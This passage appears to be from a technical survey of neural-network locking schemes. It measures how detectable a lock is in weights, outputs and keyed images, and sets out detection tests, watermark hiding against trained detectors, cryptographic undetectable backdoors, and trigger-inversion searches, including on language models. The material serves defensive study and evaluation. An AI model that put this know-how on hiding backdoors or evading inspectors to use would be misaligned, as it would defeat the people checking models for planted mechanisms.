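An inspector who has read the paper can guess the gate layer more than 6% of the time. In the 2024 version, Cai and colleagues tried only four positions in VGG13, after layers 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the last worked badly, so an owner who follows the published settings will probably use one of the other three. They estimate that a brute-force search over n candidate layers takes about n rounds of fine-tuning, or about 2ⁿ if the owner spreads the bits over an unknown number of layers. In the second case, narrowing the candidates from 16 to three reduces the number of combinations to try from 65,535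 to 7.

The location matters only to attacks that use it. The search for a forged key works without knowing where the gate layer is.

The lock's existence is the hardest of the three to hide, because a working lock makes the model fail on ordinary images, and anyone with a few labelled images will notice. But poor training or wrongly scaled images would have the same effect, and the model file can help an inspector tell these causes apart.

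### AuthNet's case against passports

Cai and colleagues call passports more perceptible for two reasons. First, passports change the network's structure and rely entirely on special layers, while AuthNet's logic is stored in the network's existing weights. Second, a passport network returns no predictions without a passport, while the two AuthNet networks in the comparison still classify plain images, with an average accuracy of 28.27%.

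The first reason is sound as far as structure goes, but the second is weaker. A passport network needs an extra input, so an inspector can tell that something is missing, but the network still gives answers with a fake passport. An AuthNet network that gets 28% right, where an ordinary one gets about 90%, is also suspicious, though the inspector will probably take a little longer to notice.

The 2024 version adds that the authentication information is hard to detect because neural networks are hard to explain. People do have trouble inferring a purpose from millions of weights, but a statistical detector only needs a regular difference between protected and baseline models. Neither version of the paper describes an attempt to find one.

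AuthNet's design also leaves a trace that an inspector can find without statistics. The owner retrains only the tail, so the head's weights don't change. An inspector who has the original network, perhaps because the owner started from a public one, can compare the two files layer by layer to find where they first differ. The gate layer is just before that point. Comparing two copies of one model locked with different keys would reveal the same boundary without the original.

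Many developers freeze the early layers during ordinary fine-tuning, so this comparison can locate a lock but doesn't prove that one exists. Once the inspector has identified the gate layer, they can shortlist possible authentication bits using the published selection rule, which picks the least active channels. An owner could make the boundary harder to detect by slightly changing the head's weights before locking the network, but would then have to measure the accuracy again.

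### A detection test

Wang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *RIGA*, define covertness for watermarks as a guessing game. A coin toss decides whether the inspector receives a watermarked model or an ordinary one. The watermark is covert if no efficient inspector can name the outcome with a probability well above one half. The same definition works for locks, but an experiment can only try particular inspectors, so it has to give them a fair chance:

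1. Train many baseline models with different random seeds, and a separate group of protected models, each with its own key. Give the baselines the same amount of extra training with the same optimiser. Otherwise the inspector may learn to recognise fine-tuning instead of the lock.
2. State what the inspector has, which should normally be everything except the key and the owner's random choices.
3. Let the inspector study labelled examples of both kinds, then judge new models. No test model should share a parent network with a model that the inspector has studied.
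4. Hold out whole architectures. An inspector who has studied AlexNet and VGG13 should also face ResNet18, because a detector may learn the quirks of one network.
5. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate beforehand, and report the share of protected models that the inspector detects at that rate.

Suppose a detector gives every model a suspicion score. The evaluator uses a separate set of baseline models to find the threshold that 5% of them exceed. In the test, 5 of 100 baseline models and 62 of 100 protected models exceed the threshold. The detection rate is 62% (95% interval roughly 52% to 72%) at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The detector classifies 157 of the 200 models correctly, or 78.5%.

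The false-alarm rate matters because most models have no lock. If an attacker scans 10,000 models from an app store and 100 of them are protected, this detector will find 62 of the 100 but also raise 495 false alarms, so only 11% of its alarms will be correct. A stricter threshold that detects only 40% of protected models but has a 0.5% false-alarm rate would raise that share to 45%. The evaluator needs many baseline models to estimate such a low rate, because even if none of 100 baselines raises an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

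### What the structure gives away

Passport layers are visible without any statistics, because a V1 file stores no scale or shift for them and the accompanying code requires a passport as input. A few ordinary networks, such as some image generators, also compute scales from a second input, so scanning a mixed set of models might raise some false alarms. The owner could hide the passport layers by storing the scales and shifts, but the model would then work without a passport.

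An AuthNet file has the same layers as its baseline, but the program that runs it has to apply the key. Image programs often rescale pixels, but usually with the same few numbers across the whole picture, so a separate multiplier for each of 1,024 positions would stand out. Keeping the key in an enclave would hide the multipliers but not the call to the enclave. An evaluator should therefore say whether the inspector gets only the model file or also the program that runs it.

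AdaLoc adds no layers either, but the zeros in place of its key weights are conspicuous. Trained weights are almost never exactly zero unless someone has pruned the network to make it smaller. Pruning usually removes the smallest weights, while AdaLoc removes the largest. If the weights in a layer follow a bell curve and the owner removes the largest 5% individually, no weights remain more than 1.96 standard deviations from the average. In a late layer of ResNet-18, which has about 2.36 million weights, an inspector would expect to find about 118,000 in that range. If the owner removes whole filters instead, the file looks more like one with pruned filters, and the lock may be harder to recognise.

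### What the weights give away

*Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* provides some direct evidence on weights by comparing the fourth convolutional layer of an AlexNet with passports to the same layer of an ordinary AlexNet. The convolution weights seem identically distributed in the two networks. The scales differ clearly, because training the passport network pushes them away from zero in both directions. The shifts are mostly negative in the ordinary network and more balanced between positive and negative values in the passport network.

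Of these, a V1 file contains only the convolution weights. The evidence therefore suggests that the visible weights look normal, but it comes from a visual check of one layer in one network. A histogram also ignores how the weights are arranged, so two layers with the same histogram may differ in ways a trained detector could use.

Anyone who obtains the scales, for example from a device's memory, could easily recognise them. Fan and colleagues list 48 scales from a network in which they hid the words "this" and "is" as a signature. All 48 have absolute values above 0.1, the default threshold in their training. A text signature also leaves a pattern, because its code uses eight signs per letter and the first is always negative. In a layer with 256 channels, which can hold 32 letters, every eighth scale would be negative. If positive and negative signs were equally likely, about one layer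 in 4.3 billion would show this pattern by chance. A random signature would avoid it. But an inspector who has the scales and shifts can already run the network, so recognising the scales matters little for the secrecy of the lock.

Cai and colleagues do not publish a similar comparison of weights for AuthNet. The first layer of the tail would be a good place to look for the mechanism, because fine-tuning trains the tail to respond to the authentication bits, and the weights applied to those bits may have grown more than the others. An inspector could compute the average size of the weights for each input channel and look for outliers. This would test both whether the mechanism exists and where it is, without needing images or a key.

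### Detectors for watermarks

Research on watermarks has gone further, because model owners also want to hide the changes a watermark makes to the weights. The first white-box watermark, from Uchida and colleagues, adds a term to the loss that makes the weights of one layer encode a message. Wang and Kerschbaum (2019) found in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* that this changes the distribution of the weights enough to be visible in a plot. According to *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021), the change is dramatic when the owner trains with Adam, a common optimiser. Cai and colleagues also use Adam to retrain AuthNet's tail. They don't add such a term to the loss, so the same trace may not appear, but the survey's finding shows why the baselines need to be trained with Adam too.

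In *RIGA*, Wang and Kerschbaum replaced visual inspection with a trained detector. For each of three watermarking methods, they trained 1,024 watermarked and 1,024 ordinary networks and taught a small neural network to tell them apart by their weights. They tested it on 100 new networks of each kind. On a network for handwritten digits, the detector's accuracy rose above 95% within ten passes through the training examples. DeepSigns, which disturbed the weights least, was the hardest method to detect, but accuracy was still above 90%. A normal-looking histogram, including the passport one, is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism is hidden.

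Wang and Kerschbaum then made the watermark harder to find by training the network against a detector. While the network learns its task and the message, a second network learns to distinguish its weights from those of ordinary networks, and the first network's loss increases whenever the second succeeds. They tested this with a new detector trained on networks whose watermarks were hidden in this way. Its accuracy rarely exceeded 60%, which they describe as slightly better than guessing.

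This is a large improvement, but at 60% accuracy the watermark is not quite invisible. With 200 test networks, a detector that guessed would reach 60% only about three times in a thousand, although the chance is higher that at least one of many readings on a curve would reach it. The accuracy figure also doesn't show what kind of errors the detector makes. A detector that recognised 20 of the 100 watermarked networks with complete certainty, and called everything else ordinary, would also score 60%, yet 20 owners would have a visible watermark. Reporting the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate would reveal this.

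The inspector in *RIGA* knew more than most attackers would. The detector's training networks had the same architecture and training data as the test networks, and the inspector knew which layer held the watermark. That makes the low accuracy after hiding more impressive. But the experiment doesn't include held-out architectures, so the accuracy above 95% before hiding may not apply to an inspector examining an unfamiliar network.

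The experimental method also applies to authentication schemes, but the accuracy figures don't. A watermark of this kind leaves the network's answers almost unchanged, while a lock has to change the answers to every plain image. AuthNet's owner does this by retraining the tail on random labels, which could leave a larger trace than a 256-bit message. However, the lock doesn't have to put a particular message into a particular layer.

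An owner could also use the hiding technique for a lock, but it would take more computation. Wang and Kerschbaum trained 500 ordinary networks for each task as references. Training that many for AuthNet on ResNet18 would raise the owner's extra training time from 124% of one baseline training to about 50,000%, though the owner could reuse the references for later locks on the same architecture. Hiding the watermarks changed the networks' accuracy by at most 1.1 points, but hiding a lock might reduce accuracy more, so a comparison should measure accuracy and visibility on the same protected models.

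More recent results show why the choice of test models matters. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025) describes a simple classifier that distinguishes original, watermarked and fine-tuned networks. On handwritten digits, it made one mistake in 7,920 samples. But each sample is a set of internal activations from one of the networks, so the samples don't represent 7,920 different networks. The classifier could score this well by recognising the particular networks it was trained on. Including fine-tuned networks as a separate class is a good precaution, since it checks that the classifier has not merely learned to detect retraining.

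The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a challenge that collected many programs for detecting hidden triggers in networks. The evaluators tested whether the detectors were over-fitted, how they performed on different kinds of networks, and whether small changes to the weights caused them to make errors. They also examined triggers that work only some of the time, which resemble weak locks. The same questions apply to detectors of authentication logic.

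### What cryptography can hide

A detection test covers only the inspectors who take part, but a proof can cover every efficient inspector. The best-known proofs are in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). They concern a dishonest trainer who delivers a classifier with a backdoor. The classifier works normally, but someone with the secret key can change its answer for any input by altering that input slightly. An authentication scheme like AuthNet does roughly the reverse, because its locked model fails until someone applies the key.

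The paper defines two levels of secrecy. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient inspector who can only send inputs and read answers can find one where the backdoored classifier differs from an honest one. It is white-box undetectable if an efficient inspector with the complete description of the classifier, including its weights, still can't tell the two kinds apart noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the inspector's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The main results are:

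| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | any classifier | certain networks with one hidden layer of random weights |
| Secrecy | black-box | white-box |
| Assumption | some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns are hard |
| After seeing altered inputs | an observer still can't make new ones | one example is enough to alter any input |

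Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check in the model file, so an inspector may find it, but without the secret key the inspector can't find an input that activates it. An inspector can't detect the random-feature backdoor even by reading every weight, but its key is a fixed change to the input, which an observer can copy. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether one backdoor could have both strengths in a natural training procedure.

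The white-box result covers only networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, which is where the trainer hides the backdoor. It does not cover ordinary deep networks, whose developers train all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept. They also suspect that a backdoor made by altering the training data would be white-box detectable, because statistical methods can already find traces of such changes. The same doubt applies to AuthNet, because its owner puts the lock into the tail through training data.

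A working authentication scheme cannot meet even the weaker definition when compared with an accurate baseline. An undetectable backdoor must preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs because a drop would reveal it, but a lock is supposed to cause that drop. At best, a protected model could pass for a badly trained one. Proving this would require showing that no efficient inspector can distinguish the locked file from a network with similarly poor accuracy and no lock. The mechanism's location and the key can stay secret even after the inspector knows that a lock exists.

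*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) uses digital signatures to authenticate users. Its ResNet-18 keeps its full accuracy with a valid key (92.26% on CIFAR-10 and 80.11% on ImageNet) and drops to about the level of guessing with an invalid one (9.91% and 0.09%). Authorised users lose no accuracy because the classifier itself doesn't change, and a separate verifier controls whether its answers are released.

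The paper's proof of undetectability applies to a watermark built from the same parts, and only to inspectors with black-box access. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that all their applications strictly require black-box access. A thief with the complete file could find the verifier, skip it and read the classifier's answers directly, so the thief wouldn't need the key, even if it is practically impossible to forge. The design makes much more sense for a model that stays on the owner's server.

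Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on hiding the key when a model learns to recognise a secret trigger only from the labels of its training examples. A white-box inspector with as many labelled examples as the installer used can reconstruct the rule for recognising the trigger, because a training procedure that can teach the rule to the model can also teach it to the inspector. A rule that is too hard for the inspector to learn is therefore also too hard to install this way. In experiments on four language models, installation and reconstruction became easier together for a secret rule with an easily learned key, but both stayed at chance level for a rule designed to be hard to learn.

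AuthNet comes close to this case, since its owner trains the tail on labelled examples of keyed and plain images. It doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because the owner also fits the key to the network's existing weights. The theorem suggests a risk mainly from dishonest customers and people who intercept keyed images. A thief who has only the file lacks the examples, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights does not by itself supply representative ones. The theorem also concerns reconstructing the rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a mechanism is present.

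### When the inspector finds nothing

A detector may do no better than guessing because the lock is well hidden or because the detector is poor. The evaluator can check this by testing the detector on something easier to find, such as AuthNet with an exaggerated signal and many more authentication bits, or a watermark that other detectors have recognised. If the detector misses that too, its failure on the normal lock is very weak evidence that the lock is well hidden.

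The number of test models also limits the conclusion. If a detector is right about 104 of 200 models, or 52%, the 95% interval runs from 45% to 59%, so the detector might be useless or modestly able to find the lock. Reducing the margin to two points either way would take about 2,400 models. At the training times Cai and colleagues report for ResNet18, which are presumably in seconds, training 1,200 baseline and 1,200 AuthNet models would take about 76 days on their server, not counting the extra training for the baselines. This may be one reason detection tests for locks are rare. Smaller networks would make a large test practical, but the result might not apply to larger ones.

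Even a precise result holds only for the access the inspector had. Someone who fails to find AuthNet in a single file might succeed after obtaining the original network or a second copy with another key. Someone may also build a better detector later, and an owner can't update the copies that thieves already have.

A lock isn't necessarily strong because a detection test fails to find it. An attacker can search for a forged key or fine-tune the whole network without detecting the lock first. Detecting a lock also doesn't break it. Passport layers were always easy to find, but attackers still had to train substitutes for them. Wang and Kerschbaum treat covertness as useful but not strictly necessary for a watermark, since it may deter people from trying to remove it. Covertness helps a lock less, because a thief whose stolen model gives wrong answers already has a reason to look for the cause.

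## Measuring how visible the mechanism is in inputs and answers

An inspector can spot a locked model by its wrong answers, without reading the weights. Suppose a baseline model is right 88% of the time and a protected model is right 22% of the time without the key, roughly as AuthNet is on VGG13. The inspector tests a model on ten labelled images and calls it suspicious if it gets five or fewer right. The baseline model fails this test about 0.4% of the time, and the protected model passes it about 1% of the time.

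AuthNet's AlexNet gets 34.84% of plain images right, so it would pass the inspector's test about 9% of the time. Using twenty images and a cut-off of twelve correct answers brings both error rates below 1%. An owner could hide the lock better by leaving the model more accurate without the key. If it were right 70% of the time, the inspector would need about 50 labelled images to keep both error rates near 5%, but many thieves would be happy with that accuracy.

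### Telling a lock from a fault

An inspector who runs a model on ten images can find that it doesn't work, but not why. The inspector can rule out the simplest faults by trying the usual pixel scales, colour channel orders and lists of class names. To measure how well inspectors can recognise a lock, an evaluator should test them on a mix of locked models and unlocked ones that are equally inaccurate, for example because their training stopped early.

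The result will depend on what the wrong answers look like. Ren and colleagues trained ActiveDaemon with four rules for labelling plain images. Their published accuracy drops imply these accuracies without the key on CIFAR-10:

| Label for plain images during training | Accuracy without the key |
|---|---|
| One fixed class | 11.30% |
| A random class | 12.42% |
| The next class in the list | 2.38% |
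| One of five candidate classes, in order | 3.73% |

A network that always answers with the same class is easy to detect. The inspector can run three unlabeled photographs of obviously different things and check whether the answers match. If its errors were spread evenly over the classes, a working network with 88% accuracy would give all three the same label only about once in 2,000 tries.

Refusing to answer is even more obvious. A broken classifier still outputs some class, so a thief who gets no answer can tell from the first query that the network is locked. The advantage is that the thief learns nothing about the right answers from a refusal.

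The next-class rule is the hardest to notice without labels, because the answers look confident and cover all the classes. With labels, the pattern is unmistakable, but it resembles a common software bug in which the list of class names is shifted by one place, and an inspector who fixes the supposed bug bypasses the lock. Because such patterns can leak information about the right answers, Ren and colleagues recommend the fixed-class or random rule, even though the other two give lower unauthorised accuracy.

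Random labels, which AuthNet also uses, leave a different trace in the confidence scores. The usual training loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the score it gives to the labelled class. If the label of a plain image is equally likely to be any of ten classes, the average loss is lowest when the network gives each class a score of 10%:

- Scores of 10% for every class give an average loss of 2.30.
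- A score of 90% for one class and 1.1% for each of the others gives an average loss of 4.06.

Training therefore pushes the network towards flat scores, meaning similar scores for every class, on plain images, though it may still be confident about training images whose random labels it has memorised. An inspector could check for flat scores with unlabelled photographs, but an untrained network also tends to give them, so the inspector may mistake this kind of lock for a training failure. For plain images, Cai and colleagues report only AuthNet's accuracy, so an evaluator would have to measure the scores.

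### Signs inside the network

An inspector who can watch the network run can also use heat maps, which can show which parts of an image contributed most to an answer. Ren and colleagues made such maps for two earlier schemes, M-LOCK, which puts a coloured patch on each image, and ADIP, which adds a pattern designed to influence the network. On plain images, the maps for both schemes highlighted the bottom of the picture, where the key would have been. This suggests where the key belongs, and an inspector can see it without any keyed images. ActiveDaemon's maps highlighted the main object with or without the key. The published maps are only a handful of examples, so they don't show how often an inspector would be right.

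Xu and colleagues compared heat maps at four layers of a network protected by their own scheme, IDEA. On plain images, the maps at all four layers resembled those of an untrained network. This is about the best concealment possible for a network that answers plain images badly. A simpler version of IDEA, which learned to imitate only the final answers, hid the mechanism less well. Its first three layers responded to plain and keyed images in nearly the same way, and the responses differed clearly only at the fourth, so an inspector with keyed images could find roughly where the mechanism acts.

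AuthNet may have a similar weakness, because its head keeps the original weights and still extracts useful features from plain images. An inspector could use a few hundred labelled images to train a small classifier on the activity at each layer. If the classifiers are accurate in the early layers but accuracy drops sharply later, the network is probably not just badly trained, and the position of the drop suggests where the tail begins. A fault in the later layers could produce the same result, so the inspector would also need to test damaged but unlocked networks for comparison.

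Keyed images should make AuthNet's authentication bits easier to find. The key search targets a rise in their average activity of two or three times the largest average in the gate layer. The measured effect on VGG13 is much smaller. In the 2024 version, Cai and colleagues report that the key changed activity by 24.24% on the authentication bits and 2.24% over all channels. If the 24.24% is relative to the bits' own normal activity, the rise is at most 12% of the target.

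The difference between the two percentages could still reveal the bits. With 10 authentication bits among 256 channels, the other 246 channels must have changed by about 1.3% on average, one eighteenth as much as the bits. But Cai and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't find the bits this way, because individual changes in the other channels are of the same order of magnitude. The average can still be this small if rises and falls cancel out. A direct test would rank the channels by how much the key raises them and count how many of the 10 bits appear in the top 10.

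Pruning may provide another sign that a model is protected, because an ordinary network can usually lose many of its smallest weights without harm. Cai and colleagues found that accuracy began to fall significantly after 60% of weights were pruned in baseline models, but after only 20% or 30% in AuthNet models. They attribute the difference to the lock's use of spare capacity. They pruned the models to see whether this would remove the lock, and didn't test whether an inspector could recognise a protected model this way.

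The early fall is in legitimate accuracy, which an inspector can't measure without keyed images. Accuracy on plain images stayed below 50% at every pruning level. A rise towards 50% would be a more useful sign of the mechanism for the inspector, because removing weights should rarely improve a network that is merely badly trained.

Not all other schemes share this weakness. IDEA's legitimate accuracy changed little below 30% pruning and then fell sharply, while ActiveDaemon's stayed above 82.17% on CIFAR-10 with up to 60% of the weights removed. Tolerance to pruning also depends on a network's size and training, so an evaluator would need to compare the protected models with pruned baselines that had received the same extra training.

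### Reconstructing the key

Research on backdoors offers a stronger test. Trigger inversion works backwards from a backdoored network to its trigger, the pattern (such as a small sticker in a photograph) that produces the attacker's chosen answer. For an image classifier, a typical search goes as follows:

1. Keep the network's weights fixed and start with an arbitrary pattern and a mask, which controls where and how strongly the pattern covers the image.
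2. Apply both to a batch of images and measure how far the network's answers are from the target answer.
3. Adjust the pattern and mask to reduce that distance, with a penalty for changing the image too much.
4. Repeat until the answers stop improving, then try the result on new images.

An inspector looking for an ordinary backdoor doesn't know the target class and may have to repeat the search for every class. For an authentication scheme, the target is the correct label, so one search is enough, but it requires labelled images.

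A search for a key can reveal that a network is locked even if it doesn't find the owner's key. A single pattern that triples accuracy on new images, as the forged key for AuthNet's VGG13 did, is strong evidence of a lock, provided that the same search doesn't help equally inaccurate unlocked networks. Ren and colleagues consider ActiveDaemon resistant because reconstructed keys don't resemble real ones and reach at most 47.66% accuracy on ImageNet. But plain images scored less than 2%, so a rise of that size would still expose the lock.

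A reconstructed trigger's appearance is often a poor guide to how well it works. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) notes that earlier methods often produced triggers quite unlike the originals, yet defenders could still use them to repair the network. Once defenders knew the backdoor's target class, they could reduce the attack's success rate to below 30% even by using random images as triggers. The paper still argues for precise reconstruction, because some newer backdoors hide the trigger among an image's natural features, and a rough search may find those features instead of the trigger.

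*What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) therefore separates finding the planted trigger from finding any trigger that works. It measures the difficulty of the second task by the number of model predictions needed, with no limit on computation. It also discusses two backdoor designs that resist inversion. GRASP shrinks the range of patterns around the trigger that activate the backdoor, and BELT suppresses near-copies of the trigger. An owner could try these techniques on a lock, since they serve the same purpose as AuthNet's sensitivity condition, but an unrelated pattern may still open the lock.

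Spreading the key over the whole image may not do much to hide it from a search. According to *InverTune* (2025), which reconstructs triggers in networks that link pictures with text, searching for a mask and pattern can also recover spread-out triggers and changes to the entire image. The search typically finishes within a few hundred steps. AuthNet's key has the same general form, a fixed pattern with a value for every pixel. This kind of search is less suited to keys that change with each image, such as those of IDEA and ActiveDaemon.

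*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes trigger inversion as computationally intensive but arguably the most successful approach in a multi-year US government competition, especially as the models grew larger. Methods for one kind of network often failed on another. Some ordinary networks also had "natural" trojans, which are accidental shortcuts learned in training, such as associating cows with grass. An inspector may therefore find a working trigger that nobody planted, which is another reason to run the search on unlocked models too.

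Text triggers are harder to search for in one respect, because words can't change by small amounts as pixels can. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares its new search method with older ones on language models. Some older methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" (a token is a word or part of a word), but only with certain combinations of model, dataset and share of poisoned training examples. The new method's lead over them was particularly large for the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". A method that finds short keys may therefore miss longer ones.

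Partial recovery can be enough to expose a mechanism. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which the model splits into four tokens. With no prior information that a backdoor existed, the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 possible tokens. A random guess would hit one of the four about once in 12,000 tries. The paper counts a recovery only if the top candidate is part of the real trigger. Near-synonyms and decoys don't count. Decoys are phrases that share some of the trigger's wording but that the model was trained to respond to harmlessly.

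Decoys would also help test authentication schemes. An evaluator could train a network to recognise a second pattern that doesn't unlock it, then check whether the search finds the real key or just any unusual pattern.

### How much the key changes an image

Someone who intercepts keyed images may notice the key in them directly. Researchers usually measure this with scores that compare each keyed image to its original. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

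PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(largest possible pixel value² ÷ mean squared change)

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every value changes by 0.1, the mean squared change is 0.01 and the PSNR is 20 decibels. PSNR doesn't depend on where the changes are, so a faint haze over the whole picture can have the same PSNR as a bright spot in one corner.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small regions in two images, multiplies the three results and averages over the image. Identical images score 1. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a trained network and adds up the weighted squared differences between their feature maps at several layers. Despite its name, it measures distance, so identical images score 0.

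Ren and colleagues and Xu and colleagues published these average scores:

| Scheme | Images | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-LOCK | CIFAR-10 | 25.0 | 0.937 | 0.0174 |
| ADIP | CIFAR-10 | 27.2 | 0.911 | 0.0118 |
| ActiveDaemon | CIFAR-10 | 32.1 | 0.944 | 0.0027 |
| IDEA | CIFAR-10 | 33.1 | 0.993 | 0.0032 |
| M-LOCK | ImageNet, 400 classes | 23.8 | 0.975 | 0.0795 |
| ADIP | ImageNet, 400 classes | 27.8 | 0.958 | 0.0747 |
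| ActiveDaemon | ImageNet, 400 classes | 27.1 | 0.894 | 0.0368 |
| IDEA | ImageNet, 10 classes | 35.4 | 0.971 | 0.0144 |

On CIFAR-10, ActiveDaemon and IDEA change a typical pixel value by about 6 on a scale of 0 to 255. M-LOCK changes pixel values by about 14 on average, but most of the change is in one place because its key is a patch. The patch also explains why M-LOCK has the best SSIM on ImageNet but the worst PSNR and LPIPS. Most regions of the image are untouched, which raises the average similarity, but a person would see the patch at once.

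ActiveDaemon's best results are for LPIPS, the measure Ren and colleagues emphasise in their summary. They trained the key-making program to reduce LPIPS and increase SSIM. A program can learn to make keys that score well on a measure without being equally hard to see, so a comparison should include at least one measure that no scheme used in training. PSNR favours IDEA on both datasets, but IDEA's key-making program also learned to limit distortion, and the ImageNet images differ between the two schemes.

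Some images can also be more conspicuous than the average PSNR indicates. Xu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.6 decibels for PSNR on CIFAR-10, so an image two standard deviations below the average of 33 would score about 30. Faint noise is easier to see against a clear sky than against grass, and an interceptor needs to notice it in only a few images to become suspicious.

AuthNet has no comparable scores. Cai and colleagues show sample images and describe the difference as trivial. They also report that the key changed the mean of the image data by 7.55% and the variance by 14.75%. Those figures are a poor measure of visibility, since shuffling all the pixels in a photograph would change neither its mean nor its variance.

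For most networks, each offset value in AuthNet's key can be as large as 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every value shifts by 0.5, PSNR is about 6 decibels. By comparison, a limit of 8/255 guarantees at least 30 decibels. These are worst-case bounds, and the actual key may change the image much less.

The bound also depends on the pixel scale, which Cai and colleagues don't state. Many programs first subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. An offset of 0.5 after this step equals 0.125 on the original scale, so the worst-case PSNR becomes 18 decibels. On a scale of 0 to 255, an offset of 0.5 would be invisible, with a PSNR of at least 54 decibels.

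The mask is a bigger problem because, in the published formula, it multiplies each pixel by at most 0.5, which at least halves the contrast between photographs at every position. Adding a fixed offset can't restore that contrast, so the PSNR computed from the average squared change can't exceed about 18 decibels on any of these scales, and a change that large would be noticeable.

The settings for MobileNet-v3 suggest that the formula or the limit is misprinted. Cai and colleagues lowered the model's limits from 0.5 to 0.3 for better concealment, but in the published formula a smaller mask value changes the picture more. The mask may instead control how strongly a pattern blends into the image, as in trigger inversion. Their code is public, so an evaluator can check how it uses the mask and measure the PSNR directly.

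A fixed key that is hard to see in any one keyed image can become visible across many of them. With AuthNet's published formula, the interceptor doesn't need the originals to estimate the key. At each pixel position, the mask multiplies the spread of values across images, and the offset shifts their average. Suppose that at some position ordinary photographs have an average of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.25, while intercepted images have 0.30 and 0.10. The mask value there is about 0.10 ÷ 0.25 = 0.4, and the offset is about 0.30 − 0.4 × 0.47 = 0.11. With 100 images, the estimate of the spread would typically be off by about 7%. An evaluator should test inspectors on sets of keyed images as well as single ones.

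Copying or averaging intercepted keys would probably not work well against a scheme whose keys depend on the image. When Ren and colleagues added the ActiveDaemon key for one CIFAR-10 image to a different image, accuracy was 12.54%, little better than the 11.30% without any key.

A key that people can't see must still affect the protected network's output, so anyone who has stolen the network can use it to detect keyed images. They can run a set of intercepted images through the network and check whether it classifies them unusually well. With ActiveDaemon, the network's owner also has a separate program that reads the user's identity from a keyed image. Across 18 identities, the program recovered between 98.5% and 99.9% of the hidden bits.

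These scores don't apply to passports or AdaLoc, which leave the user's images unchanged. A comparison table should list their scores as "not applicable" rather than perfect, because their users still have to supply a key that someone could intercept.

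## Applying the three measures to language models

People use the same language model for many tasks, such as conversation, coding and translation, so a single accuracy figure isn't enough to measure a lock's effect. The owner may also want the model to stay useful for some tasks without the key. For example, the owner might let anyone chat with it but let only licensed doctors ask it medical questions. Poor medical answers without the key would then be intended, but poor general conversation would be a fault.

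### Scores for each access level

An evaluator has to test public and restricted tasks, both with and without the key, and each result needs its own comparison:

| Tasks | Without the key, compare with | With the key, compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Public | a baseline model trained on the public data | the same baseline model |
| Restricted | a model that never learned the restricted material | a model that learned the restricted material without a lock |

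The accuracy floor for restricted tasks is often above random guessing, because a model without specialized medical training can still answer some medical questions using its general training.

Researchers often measure general ability by the average loss on new text, with the token that actually came next as the correct label. Perplexity expresses the same result in another form:

perplexity = e^loss

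A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Small differences in loss can matter. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 3.13 for a model with 180 million weights and 2.79 for one with 650 million, which correspond to perplexities of about 23 and 16. The larger model is much more capable.

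Computation cost needs different units too, because a reply may have ten tokens or ten thousand. An evaluator should report the extra time per token, the extra time per load or user session, and any tokens the key adds to the prompt.

### Two models in one file

El Feghali and colleagues designed Tiered Language Models, which store a public model and a keyed model in one file. Like most language models, these are transformers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP, whose neurons process each token separately.

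The key is a list of swaps, each of which exchanges two attention heads or two MLP neurons from different layers. The swaps move about 5% of the weights without changing their values. Anyone who runs the file without the key gets the public model.

Shuffling a finished model doesn't work. When El Feghali and colleagues swapped 5% of the weights in Qwen-3-8B, an existing model, its accuracy on the exam questions of MMLU fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. The model has to learn both arrangements from the start:

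1. The owner chooses the swaps at random.
2. In joint pretraining, the program trains both arrangements on the same public text. The weights named in the key learn only from the keyed arrangement's errors, while all other weights learn equally from both. The public arrangement can't adjust the keyed weights to suit itself, so it learns to rely on the others.
3. In private fine-tuning, the program freezes the other weights and trains only the keyed ones, in the keyed arrangement, on restricted data. The public model still contains these weights, so the loss includes a penalty for any change in the public model's predictions.

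### What each arrangement can do

El Feghali and colleagues pretrained the two models on English web text and tested three kinds of restricted ability. The clearest test used 400 invented people, each with an age, profession, hobby and salary. They trained the 180M model on these people's biographies in the keyed arrangement, then gave it three of a person's details and checked whether it completed the fourth exactly. It recalled every detail with the key but none without it at any point in training.

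The 650M model learned Spanish in the same way. Its loss on Spanish text fell steadily with the key but didn't improve in the public arrangement. Its loss on English stayed stable in both cases.

The third ability was following instructions. A judge model preferred the keyed model's answers more than 85% of the time, up from about 50% before fine-tuning, while the public model's win rate fell to about 15%. The two final rates add up to about 100%, so the judge was probably comparing the two models' answers with each other. If so, the result shows a large difference between the models but doesn't show how good the keyed model is, and the drop in the public model's win rate doesn't mean it got worse.

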